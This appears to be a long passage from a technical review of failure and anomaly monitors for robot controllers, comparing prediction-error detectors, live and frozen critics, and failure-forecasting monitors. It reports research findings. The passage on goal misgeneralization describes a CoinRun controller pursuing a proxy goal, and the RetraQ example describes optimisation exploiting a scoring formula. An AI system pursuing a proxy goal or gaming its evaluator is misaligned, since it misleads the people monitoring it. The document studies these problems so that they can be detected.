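Some faults produce no unusual observations. Suppose a gripper slides along a rail, and its state is its position and speed. In normal operation, its position averages 15 cm with a standard deviation of 8 cm, and its speed averages 0 cm/s with a standard deviation of 5 cm/s. The gripper is at 10 cm, moving at 4 cm/s, when the controller commands an acceleration of 20 cm/s² for a tenth of a second. A worn motor delivers only half that acceleration.

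| | Position | Speed | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the command | 10.00 cm | 4 cm/s | 1.0 |
| Afterwards, healthy motor | 10.50 cm | 6 cm/s | 1.8 |
| Afterwards, worn motor | 10.45 cm | 5 cm/s | 1.3 |

With two measurements, the 5% threshold is about 6, so a detector that checks single states does not raise an alarm. The worn motor produces a more typical state than the healthy one. A critic may not detect the wear either, because the controller can push for longer and reach the target only slightly late.

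The fault becomes obvious once the detector includes the command. A model of the healthy gripper predicts a speed of 6 cm/s. If its prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm/s, a speed of 5 cm/s is ten standard deviations from the prediction.

Comparing the prediction with what happened reveals the fault. Checking whether several such models disagree would not, because their inputs, the state and the command, are both familiar, so they would all predict 6 cm/s.

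### Errors in predicting the next state

Danesh and Fern created a set of tests for detectors based on prediction errors in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). They trained controllers in seven simulated environments, ranging from a balancing pole to a four-legged robot, and introduced one of eight types of fault at a random moment in each test episode. Four types affected the sensors: random noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and a slow drift. The other four changed the dynamics through wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, or altered body parts, such as a weaker engine. Danesh and Fern avoided faults that made the controller fail almost immediately, because those are easy to detect and leave no time for a warning.

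Their main detector uses recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier observations, to predict a range of possible next observations. The anomaly score is the average absolute difference between these predictions and the actual observation. The AUROC, averaged over this detector and three simpler ones, was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults and between 0.77 and 0.83 for changes in dynamics, depending on the environment. The changes in dynamics were harder to detect, although they generally reduced the controllers' reward more.

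The detectors also raised alarms on roughly 10% of normal time steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one helped detect slow drift, because the error had time to grow, but it made readings stuck at zero harder to detect.

The main detector predicted future observations from past ones, without using the controller's commands. It therefore could not compare a movement with the commanded force, which may explain some of its difficulty with changes in dynamics.

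Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, included the commands. Their detector, PEDM, consists of five networks that each receive the current state and action and output a normal distribution over the next state. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, which gives 1,000 in total, and compares each one with the state that actually followed. For a state with n numbers, the anomaly score is the smallest mean squared error:

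score = min_{b,k} (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ⁽ᵇ,ᵏ⁾ − sᵢ)²

Here ŝ⁽ᵇ,ᵏ⁾ is draw k from network b, and s is the actual next state.

Using the minimum prevents ordinary randomness from setting off the alarm. If a block on a slippery surface can stop anywhere within several centimetres, most draws will be wrong even when nothing unusual has happened, but at least one will probably be close. Haider and colleagues found that the minimum worked better than the mean, median or maximum. With enough draws, a detector could in theory match even an abnormal outcome closely, but they did not observe this problem with 200 draws per network.

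They tested PEDM on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, running, reaching for a point and pushing an object. At a random moment, they changed the robot's mass, scaled its commands, added a constant or noise to its commands, or applied an outside force. Scaling the commands is the same type of fault as the half-strength motor. The table gives the average AUROC for severe disturbances. The nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to the most similar recordings. The disagreement column uses the variance of PEDM's 1,000 draws.

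| Task | Nearest neighbours, states only | Nearest neighbours, with actions and next states | Disagreement between predictions | PEDM's prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing) | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Pusher (pushing) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Reacher (reaching) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

CartPole is the clearest real counterpart to the worn motor. Its controller corrected even strong disturbances so well that the pole stayed in familiar positions. Detectors that checked only the states were no better than guessing, while PEDM separated normal steps from disturbed ones almost perfectly. On HalfCheetah, the disturbances also changed the states, so PEDM had little advantage over those detectors.

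Disagreement did worse than prediction error on every task. Haider and colleagues suggest that the networks often made similar, overconfident mistakes on abnormal transitions. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) later compared 15 detectors in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* and found the same ranking, with PEDM averaging 0.92 and disagreement 0.86.

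These results are evidence against using disagreement between models of the next state, but only indirect evidence against using disagreement between critics. Haider and colleagues left out Sedlmeier and colleagues' critic-based method because it works only with a fixed list of actions. Rotman and colleagues' video-streaming experiment did include critics, but neither critic disagreement nor novelty detection was better on every measure.

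PEDM is poor at detecting slow sensor drift. On Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, it scored 0.99 or more for random noise in every environment, but only 0.57 for slow drift on CartPole and 0.63 on Walker2D, a two-legged robot. A drifting sensor changes so little from one step to the next that no single prediction is far off.

### Patterns over several steps

Dust on a camera lens distorts every image in a similar way. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier tests neglected such faults because they added new random noise at each step. A persistent error is easier to detect over a longer period. Suppose a sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, the average of ten errors has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If one error persists for all ten steps, the average has a standard deviation of 1, about three times as large, even though each reading is as noisy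 as before.

To test this, Nasvytis and colleagues trained controllers in environments that already contained random noise. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated over time while its strength stayed the same. In the simplest version, the noise Y followed

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where φ sets how much of the previous error persists and εₜ is new random noise. In some tests the noise distorted only the observations, and in others it disturbed the state itself and so changed the dynamics.

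Their detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each number in the state and calculates hundreds of statistics from them, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. A separate isolation forest scores the statistics for each number, and DEXTER averages the scores. An isolation forest consists of many trees that split the recorded data at random points, and an unusual case usually ends up on its own after only a few splits.

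An extended version, DEXTER+C, adds up small excesses over time. If Aₜ is DEXTER's score and Ā is its average in normal operation, then

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Suppose Ā is 0.40 and the alarm threshold for S is 0.50. A fault that raises the score to 0.45 may be impossible to recognise on any single step, but it adds 0.05 to S at each step, so S crosses the threshold on the eleventh. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1% of normal episodes would cross it.

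Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the values in the window. The other measures how similar the last value x_w is to the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(−Σᵢ (x_w − xᵢ)² / σ²)

The constants s and σ set the scale. With s = 1.5 and σ² = 4, the readings 2, 2, 2, 2 have an average of 2 and a similarity of 1.5. The readings 1, 3, 1, 3 have the same average but a similarity of 0.2. The average therefore responds to changes in the signal's level, and the similarity to changes in its shape. On CartPole with light sensor noise correlated from one step to the next, the average alone scored 0.80, the similarity 0.70, and both together 0.90.

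The next table compares the three methods by AUROC. The ranges cover different strengths and patterns of noise.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, correlated sensor noise | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Reacher, correlated sensor noise | 0.50–0.87 | 0.60–0.97 | 0.77–0.87 |
| CartPole, correlated noise in the dynamics | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Reacher, correlated noise in the dynamics | 0.50–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.70–0.87 |
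| Reacher, severe scaling of commands | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Reacher, severe outside force | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

DEEDEE scored higher than DEXTER in 16 of the 24 tests with correlated noise. It also trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. But PEDM was much better at detecting most abrupt, severe changes. On CartPole with severely scaled commands, the version of PEDM that adds up its scores over time raised an alarm after 1.7 steps on average, while DEXTER+C took 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

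DEXTER's results on CartPole call for caution because it scored higher for minor disturbances than for severe ones in all five categories, the opposite of what a detector of change should do. The test itself may be the cause. Its abnormal steps always come later in an episode than the normal ones, so a score that naturally rises during an episode will look like successful detection. Mittag and colleagues found that one detector in OOD-RL-Bench, which looks for instability in the robot's movement, scored 0.81 on episodes that contained no fault.

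### Changes that do not matter to the task

None of these scores includes the reward. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards in their recordings, the detectors' outputs stayed the same. The detectors therefore cannot measure how much a change matters to the task. When the worn motor is lifting a light block, the controller can compensate for an error of 1 cm/s by pushing for longer, but the same error could cause a collision if the motor has to stop the block before it hits a wall. PEDM would give both transitions the same score, whereas an accurate critic would give them different values.

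A disturbance can be easy to detect yet do little harm. On CartPole, PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.96 on severe disturbances that reduced the controller's reward by only 2%. Such alarms would help an engineer who wants to replace a motor before it breaks, but most would needlessly interrupt an operator who has to decide whether to stop the robot.

Haider and colleagues argue that the size of a change is still a useful guide. When they altered the physics or the commands by only 1%, PEDM scored between 0.47 and 0.58, but the controllers performed almost as well as before, so there was little reason to raise an alarm. As they increased an outside force on the reaching robot, detection improved and the reward fell. However, they chose disturbances whose size was related to the loss of reward, and they acknowledge that the dynamics could change drastically without affecting the reward.

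A monitor that watches observations and transitions can also miss failures, because a model that has learned to predict a common failure will not flag it when it happens again.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) trains the controller on the same data as a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will respond. To connect prediction errors with failure, it assumes that the controller is unreliable wherever the world model's errors are high. This is plausible when both lack the same experience, but the world model has to predict much more than the controller needs. A curtain moving behind the robot can cause large prediction errors without making the block any harder to lift.

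## The case for letting the critic keep learning after deployment

Nearly all the monitors described so far keep the weights they had at the end of training. Some researchers think this is the main problem. A frozen critic that overrates a worn grip will keep making the same mistake however many blocks the robot drops, although every drop is evidence that the prediction was wrong. If the critic kept learning, it would use the robot's failures to correct its predictions.

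### How a live critic corrects its predictions

Suppose a grip used to succeed in 80% of attempts, and the critic correctly gives it a value of 0.80. The gripper's pads then wear down, and the grip succeeds only 30% of the time. A live critic moves its value a little towards each new outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

V ← V + α(Y − V)

The table gives the average value after different numbers of attempts with the worn gripper, where α is the step size. The critic in the last column also keeps learning, but it averages over every attempt it has seen, including 1,000 from before the wear.

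| Attempts since the wear | Frozen critic | Live critic, α = 0.1 | Live critic, average of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

If the critic averages over all attempts, its step size shrinks as experience grows, so it learns almost nothing from the change. A fixed step size avoids this but makes the critic less accurate when nothing has changed. If the success rate had stayed at 80%, the value with α = 0.1 would still vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, because each success or failure moves it. The average of 1,000 attempts would have a standard deviation of about 0.013.

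A live critic also corrects itself only after a failure. It can adapt to a worn gripper or a new kitchen because those conditions last for many attempts, but it is no better than a frozen critic the first time it receives an unfamiliar image.

### Why some researchers reject a separate training phase

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to what they call measurable deployment, where the controller cannot reach the best possible behaviour with its limited size, time and data, but still receives a reward signal in use. They exclude a checkers program that has provably solved the game, because more learning could not improve it.

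They argue that such a controller should never stop learning, because its surroundings and its goal can change. Its own actions cause some of the changes, as when a recommendation system alters what its users like. However long the training phase was, the controller will also meet new situations, because the world is far more complex than any program inside it can represent. They also cite earlier work in which a program that kept adjusting did better than one that settled, even in an unchanging environment, when the observations left out part of the state, as camera images usually do.

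Researchers tested the argument on a simulated pendulum with a rusting joint. The program had to swing a rod upright and keep it there while friction grew over a single run of 250,000 steps. It learned the value of each action and used those values to choose actions, so its critic was also its controller. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy and ran it without further updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the live program. On the rusting one, they did worse because they had never learned the larger pushes that a stiff joint needs. The pattern held across 30 runs.

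This is a fairly direct comparison of live and frozen values, but it measured the reward the program collected, not how well the values predicted failure. The conditions also favoured learning, because the rust built up gradually and the program received a reward at every step.

The commercial examples had similarly good feedback. Lyft's matching system updates its value estimates from the results of real matches, so it is a live critic. Behdin and colleagues report that the system let drivers complete millions of extra rides a year and added more than $30 million in annual revenue. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and it takes about two hours to deploy a model and collect new training data. After this training, the tool showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A programmer can reject a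 bad suggestion with little harm done, but a robot arm may have to break something to get comparable feedback.

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) adopts a principle called temporal uniformity, under which a program's algorithms treat every moment alike. There are "no special training periods", and any training signal must be available at every step. In the plan's basic design, the controller and its value functions run and learn at every step, so the critic is never frozen.

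Sutton and colleagues accept that departing from this principle may sometimes be better. They also describe the plan as basic research without immediate applications. Much of it concerns problems that a critic learning after deployment would have to solve. The first of its twelve steps is to find algorithms that set a separate step size for each input feature. Such an algorithm could learn quickly about features whose meaning is changing and slowly about the rest, which would ease the trade-off between adapting and staying accurate. Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, and they discuss its research agenda in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

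### Adapting to sudden changes

Rust builds up slowly, which gives a program time to adjust, but other changes are abrupt. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) studies sudden changes that are impossible to anticipate and absent from training. Engineers can prepare for some of them by training on a wide range of conditions, but covering enough conditions may take an impractical amount of data. They can also take the robot out of service and retrain it, but the robot first has to work badly in the new conditions for a while to collect the data.

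Balloch built small grid worlds in which a rule changes without warning. In one, a yellow key opens the door until the rule changes and only a blue key works. The old behaviour then fails at once, giving the program plenty of evidence of the change. In another, lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to cross, which opens a shortcut. The old route still works, so the program may never detect the change. Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains its controller inside that model, adapted to the new key but never found the shortcut.

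A critic that keeps learning can also miss changes in what is safe. If a low value keeps the robot away from a certain grip, the critic gets no evidence that the grip has become safe. Similarly, a monitor that stops the robot at every alarm collects no evidence about which alarms were false.

Balloch proposes changing only the knowledge that the new conditions contradict. A method called WorldCloner stores its model of the environment as explicit rules, so it can rewrite the rule about the lava and leave the others unchanged. WorldCloner found the shortcut that Dreamer missed, although Dreamer adapted faster to the new key.

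### A monitor that learns from every outcome

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a live monitor on robots. The monitor, SFF, learns from one label per episode, which records whether the robot succeeded, instead of from rewards. It plays no part in training the controller, but it is closely related to a critic, because the probability of success is a value when success is the only reward.

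SFF monitors a VLA. Each time the VLA chooses its next movements, a small network converts the VLA's internal activations into 128 features. Engineers train this network before deployment and then freeze it. SFF appends a constant and the fraction of the time limit already used, forming a vector z of 130 numbers. Its risk score is the weighted sum θ·z, and only the 130 weights in θ change after deployment.

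After episode e, the monitor chooses the weights that minimise

Σₖ ρ^(e−k) (1/nₖ) Σ_c (yₖ − θ·z_c)² + a‖θ − θ̄‖²

yₖ is 1 if episode k failed and 0 if it succeeded, nₖ is the number of scores in that episode, and θ̄ holds the weights from before deployment. The full version has another small term that keeps the calculation stable. Failed episodes tend to last longer, and dividing by nₖ keeps that extra length from giving them more influence. Setting ρ to 0.999 makes older episodes count slightly less.

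The last term, the anchor, stops a few unusual outcomes from overturning what the monitor learned before deployment. Suppose the monitor had only one weight, multiplied by a constant input of 1, so that its score was the same for every attempt. With an original score of 0.20 and a = 10, the anchor would have the same effect as ten earlier episodes with a failure rate of 20%. Ignoring the slow fading of old episodes, the score would be 0.45 after seven failures in ten attempts and 0.60 after 28 in 40. Unlike moving the alarm threshold, the same calculation with 130 weights can also change which features count as signs of trouble, and so which attempts get the highest scores.

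The threshold τ has its own rule, which applies only after a successful episode:

τ ← τ + 0.05 × (F − 0.1)

F is 1 if the alarm went off during the episode and 0 otherwise. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one in ten successful episodes sets off the alarm.

Only successful episodes adjust the threshold, because an alarm during a failed episode is correct. When every episode could adjust it, correct alarms raised the threshold too. On one set of simulated tasks, the monitor then caught only 29% of failures by the end of the episode, compared with 94% under the success-only rule.

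### Results in simulation

Jadhav and colleagues tested SFF on SmolVLA, a small VLA, in simulated household tasks. After 200 normal episodes, conditions changed every 60 episodes without notice. The light dimmed, objects changed colour, the camera moved, the gripper's fingers lost friction or the robot's movements became weaker. One of the five sets of tasks used different changes, including reworded instructions.

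They measured AUROC by comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task, so a monitor could not score well just by identifying the harder tasks. They also ignored scores from later than the end of the shortest successful attempt at that task. A monitor that used only elapsed time would therefore score 0.5, which removes the advantage that elapsed time may have given Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress monitor. The table covers episodes 21 to 60 after each change.

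| Tasks | Frozen monitor | SFF | Full retraining when a detector signals a change | Novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.663 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.672 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.759 | 0.796 |
| Spatial, new seeds | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.671 | 0.756 |
| Spatial, different controller | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.632 | 0.629 |

SFF beat the frozen monitor on four of the five sets, but the gains were small. On LIBERO-10, which the researchers had named in advance as the main test, the 95% confidence interval for the gain just included zero. The novelty detector, which uses no outcome labels after deployment, did much better than SFF on LIBERO-Goal and much worse on LIBERO-10.

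The alarms also came somewhat earlier. On LIBERO-10, SFF flagged 48% of failures in less time than the task's shortest success took, compared with 39% for the frozen monitor, and it had slightly fewer early false alarms. Its overall false-alarm rate was 8–9%, close to the 10% target, but rose to 19–37% when both the lighting and the objects changed.

Another result counts against the more ambitious versions of continual learning. Jadhav and colleagues first built a monitor that trained its whole network during use by temporal-difference learning, which is closer to the live critic of the Alberta Plan. Its hidden layers barely changed, and it was never clearly better than the frozen monitor. Their later success came from an exact refit of the last layer after each episode.

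The gain also did not depend on forgetting old conditions. Removing the factor ρ, so that every past episode counted equally, changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. Resetting the weights to their original values at each change of condition made the monitor worse on all five sets. The monitor apparently learned signs of failure that carried over from one condition to the next, unlike in the worn-gripper example, where old experience only hurts performance.

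### Results on recorded robot runs

The researchers then replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real SO-101 robot arms. For each test, they trained a monitor on ten runs of one task and used five more to set its threshold. After the remaining runs of that task, they switched without warning to another task or, in a few cases, to another version of the controller. Each task had its own separately trained copy of the VLA, so changing the task also changed the network whose activations the monitor read.

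| Controller | Frozen monitor | Full reset at the switch | Retraining every 20 runs | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.624 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.656 |

Over the first ten runs after the switch, SFF and the frozen monitor both averaged 0.53, which is close to guessing. By runs 21 to 30, SFF had reached 0.71, while the frozen monitor was still close to guessing at 0.51. SFF therefore needed failures under the new conditions before it could predict them.

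Jadhav and colleagues planned the comparison between SFF and the frozen monitor in advance for three of the VLAs, and SFF did better for all three. They label the averages, the SmolVLA figures in the table, and the comparisons with resetting and retraining as exploratory.

The test was particularly hard for the frozen monitor, because it had learned from ten runs of a different task. Crosby and colleagues' frozen value model, trained on 200 runs of every task, caught as many failures after its controller was retrained as before. The difference suggests that a well-trained monitor can still work after the controller is updated on the same task, but may fail when the task changes. Engineers usually know when they have given a robot a new task, and could then train a new monitor. SFF's advantage over a monitor that starts again at the right moment was only 0.044.

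SFF needs little computing power or memory. It took about 2 milliseconds per decision on one processor core of a small robot computer, and its memory use stayed at one megabyte. But it ran only on recordings, so its alarms never affected what a robot did.

### Retraining between rounds of deployment

Engineers can also freeze the critic during use and update it at intervals. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a VLA that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The value function, like that of Du and colleagues, predicts the number of steps left until success, but a failed attempt also brings a large negative reward. Unlike SFF, it is a critic in the full sense, because it predicts total reward and its predictions help to train the controller.

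In each round, the robots attempt the task with fixed weights while people label the outcomes and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. The engineers then train the value function on all the data collected for that task so far. It learns from what happened in each attempt rather than from its own predictions about later steps, so it avoids the way errors spread in Q-learning. The engineers use the new values to mark which recorded actions did better than expected, train the controller on those marks and deploy it again.

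At each round, Amin and colleagues start both networks from the original pre-trained weights rather than the previous round's. They found that this helped avoid drift, in which small faults build up from one update to the next.

Two rounds of 300 attempts each raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly, with 960 attempts per round, became slower after the first round but reached twice its original speed after the second. In a stricter test, where the shirt's collar had to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts produced a controller that succeeded 97% of the time.

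These results show that values retrained on real failures can improve a controller. Amin and colleagues did not test the value function as an alarm, and it would be flawed in that role because it is fitted to attempts by earlier controllers and human demonstrators. If the new controller is better, the value function will tend to underrate it until the next round of training.

Jadhav and colleagues tried the same schedule with their much smaller monitor, retraining it on all past runs every 20 runs. This came close to SFF on the real arms, as the table shows. In simulation, they tried retraining on all labels on two task sets, and it scored lower than the frozen monitor on both (0.672 against 0.719, and 0.660 against 0.705).

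### What the defenders of freezing reply

A critic needs outcomes to keep learning, and Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that these are often missing outside the laboratory. Without any reward, they write, "there is nothing to learn from". Even π*0.6 depends on people to judge each attempt.

Jadhav and colleagues measured how poor labels affect SFF. On the real-arm recordings, hiding half of the outcomes lowered its AUROC by 0.060, about half of its advantage over the frozen monitor. Reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered it by 0.036, and delivering every outcome five episodes late lowered it by 0.021. In simulation, where the monitor had many more episodes to learn from, missing and late labels made little difference, but wrong ones still did some harm. Anyone who can influence the recorded outcomes can therefore affect what the monitor learns.

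A network that trains only on data from new conditions may also lose its ability to handle the old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual remedies as limiting changes to important weights, mixing old examples with new ones, and adding new parts to the network for new tasks. It notes that these methods typically assume someone announces when the task changes, which rarely happens in use.

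SFF largely avoids forgetting because most of its network is fixed and its past episodes keep nearly all their influence. After the simulated conditions changed and then returned to normal, it ranked failures at least as well as the frozen monitor on four sets of tasks and scored 0.002 lower on the fifth.

However, SFF was less accurate than the frozen monitor when nothing had changed. On the real-arm recordings before the switch, SFF averaged 0.56 and the frozen monitor 0.62. SAFE, the earlier failure detector, reached 0.68 without any updates. Jadhav and colleagues explain that, with so few outcomes from a task the monitor had just learned, the updates added more noise than information. To a lesser extent, SFF also did worse than the frozen monitor in simulation, on four of the five sets before the first change. An engineer who expects stable conditions therefore has a good reason to freeze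 the monitor.

Updating also undermines the tests done before release. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed controller's test results also go out of date when conditions no longer match those of the test. They recommend testing continually during use and keeping a fallback controller ready.

The objection is weaker for a monitor than for a controller. Updating SFF does not change the controller's weights, so tests of the controller without the monitor remain valid. Engineers could also run the original monitor alongside the updated one, which would add about a millisecond per decision, and switch back if the original ranked recent failures better. That comparison also needs outcome labels, and enough failures to tell the two monitors apart.

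## Does the critic's score fall when the controller fails?

An alarm based on value works only if failures score lower than successes. The critic learns to give low scores to failures like those in its training data, but when a failure is unfamiliar, its score may fall, stay the same, or rise. Suppose the critic outputs 0.80 during a lift, and the arm then loses the block in a way that never happened in training. If the output falls to 0.30, the alarm goes off. If it stays near 0.80, the monitor misses the failure. If it rises to 0.90, the monitor ranks the failed attempt above good ones, and over many such failures its AUROC drops below 0.5.

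Experiments have produced all three results, so supporters and opponents of critic-based alarms can both point to evidence.

### When the score falls

Supporters can cite Du and colleagues, whose critic's output jumped so sharply after unfamiliar mistakes that the alarm easily detected them. *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how a critic's output changes during a failure. Its World Critic Model, a critic for VLAs, receives several recent images instead of one. Besides the return, it learns to predict a compressed version of the next image, which is meant to teach it how scenes change over time.

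They trained the critic on 5,000 successful and 2,000 failed attempts in simulation, then plotted its output during new attempts:

- In successful attempts, the output rose steadily.
- When the gripper turned at random, the output fell sharply.
- When the gripper moved about at random without turning, the output fell only slightly, because the gripper sometimes came closer to the object by chance.
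- When the robot aimed slightly to one side of the object, the output rose during the approach and fell later, as the attempt went wrong.

The last case limits how early an alarm can sound, because a slightly misplaced approach looks much like a good one until the grasp fails.

Fei and colleagues also trained a separate critic for each of several tasks on a real arm, using 500 attempts per task, some of them failures. A critic's output generally fell during failed attempts. But it also dipped during successful ones, such as when the arm paused or bumped into the table, so an alarm triggered by every dip would often be false.

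These plots are limited evidence about unfamiliar failures because, in simulation, the test failures were new examples of the kinds of failure that the critic had trained on. The researchers also did not measure what share of failures an alarm would catch.

### When the score rises

The best-documented example of a misleading score comes from CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe and colleagues introduced. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained a controller and critic on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The controller still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

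Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) report in the published version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that this behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a controller keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal.

The researchers then tested whether the critic had made the same mistake. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without, and averaged the critic's output for each group. The output was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else. The coin made no statistically significant difference at any stage.

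Koch and colleagues also calculated how strongly each pixel affected the critic's output. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. This test is harder to interpret, because dangerous objects such as buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the critic's output. They therefore relied only on the size of each effect, and they accept that the coin may have had some influence.

A simple model shows why training did not prevent the mistake. Let W be 1 when the wall is close and 0 otherwise, and let C be the same for the coin. Consider critics of the form

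V = wW + (1 − w)C

At the end of every training level, W and C are both 1, so V is 1 for any weight w, and training does not favor one weight over another. When the coin is moved away from the wall, V is 1 − w at the coin and w at the bare wall. The experiment suggests that the real critic was close to w = 1. More training levels of the same kind would not have corrected this, because the coin would still have been next to the wall.

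The controller had learned something different again, even though it shared most of its network with the critic. To show this, Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The character kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall. If the controller had learned to seek the states that the critic scored highest, the character would have stopped at the wall or returned to it.

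The controller had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to give a high value to being at the wall. In training, moving right and being at the wall both led to the coin. No training level had anything beyond the wall, so training never corrected the controller for going too far.

The invented values below illustrate what a monitor would receive during a failed run with a solid wall. The coin is worth 10, and the discount is 0.999, as in the experiment. The true value at the start is above zero because the controller sometimes runs into the coin by accident.

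| Moment | True value | Critic's output |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the level | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Just after running past the coin | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| At the end wall | 0.0 | 9.9 |
| 100 steps later, still at the wall | 0.0 | 9.9 |

Neither an alarm for low values nor one for falling values would go off. Once the character is at the wall, the temporal-difference error at each step is 0.999 × 9.9 − 9.9, or about −0.01, which is easy to miss. Comparing outputs 100 steps apart gives a shortfall of about 0.94, so an alarm based on lack of progress might eventually go off, but only long after the controller had missed the coin.

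With the permeable wall, the critic's output would fall after the character went through. The fall could trigger an alarm, but it would be unrelated to the missed coin.

The difference between controller and critic could also help a monitor detect failures. Koch and colleagues point out that a controller might learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. The critic's output would then fall when the controller ran past the coin.

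Fei and colleagues describe a similar problem on a real robot. When they trained controllers to fold cloth and towels using a critic that received only one image, the arm tended to push its gripper into the table until the motors stalled. They say this happened because successful grasps were usually at table height, and a single image does not show whether contact with the table is helpful or harmful. The World Critic Model's output dropped noticeably during such collisions.

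A critic is more likely to give failures high scores when the controller has trained against it. In *RetraQ*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example from an artificial problem where each action is 16 numbers and a fixed formula replaces the learned critic. They repeatedly moved the actions in whatever direction raised the score and retrained the controller on the results. After 30 rounds, the formula predicted a result of 1.50, but the true result was −16.8, down from 0.39 for the original controller.

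### When the score barely moves

A critic can also give successes and failures almost the same score. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found this in Cosmos Policy, a robot model that chooses actions and predicts both future images and a value for success. They started with successful recordings from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. From some point in each recording, they altered the robot's movements, for example by making it grip too weakly or let go too early. They ran every altered version in the simulator to check whether it failed.

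The table shows how the released model scored these attempts on four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Failures scored above 0.5 | Successes scored 0.5 or below | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.1% | 30.5% | 0.497 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 65.7% | 36.6% | 0.518 |
| LIBERO-Object | 54.5% | 57.4% | 0.464 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 99.7% | 0.479 |

On LIBERO-Goal, the average value was 0.601 for failing attempts and 0.603 for successful ones. On LIBERO-10, the model gave low scores to nearly all attempts, whether they failed or succeeded, so its low scores for failures are not evidence that it performed better there. Moving the threshold would not help on any of the four sets, since the AUROC was always close to chance.

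Most of the scenes were familiar, because 431 of the 484 failing attempts on LIBERO-Goal came from recordings that were also in the model's official training data. In those attempts, only the altered movements were new.

This test was harder than monitoring in one respect. The model scored a sequence of movements from a starting situation, so the score resembles Q more than V. A monitor also receives the images that follow, and recognising a block on the floor is easier than predicting that a grip will be too weak. Xu and colleagues ran a test closer to monitoring on 225 attempts to operate drawers and doors in RoboCasa, another simulator. They used the value predicted three-quarters of the way through each attempt. The released model's AUROC was 0.634, which is better than guessing but too low for a good alarm.

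### Critics in new scenes

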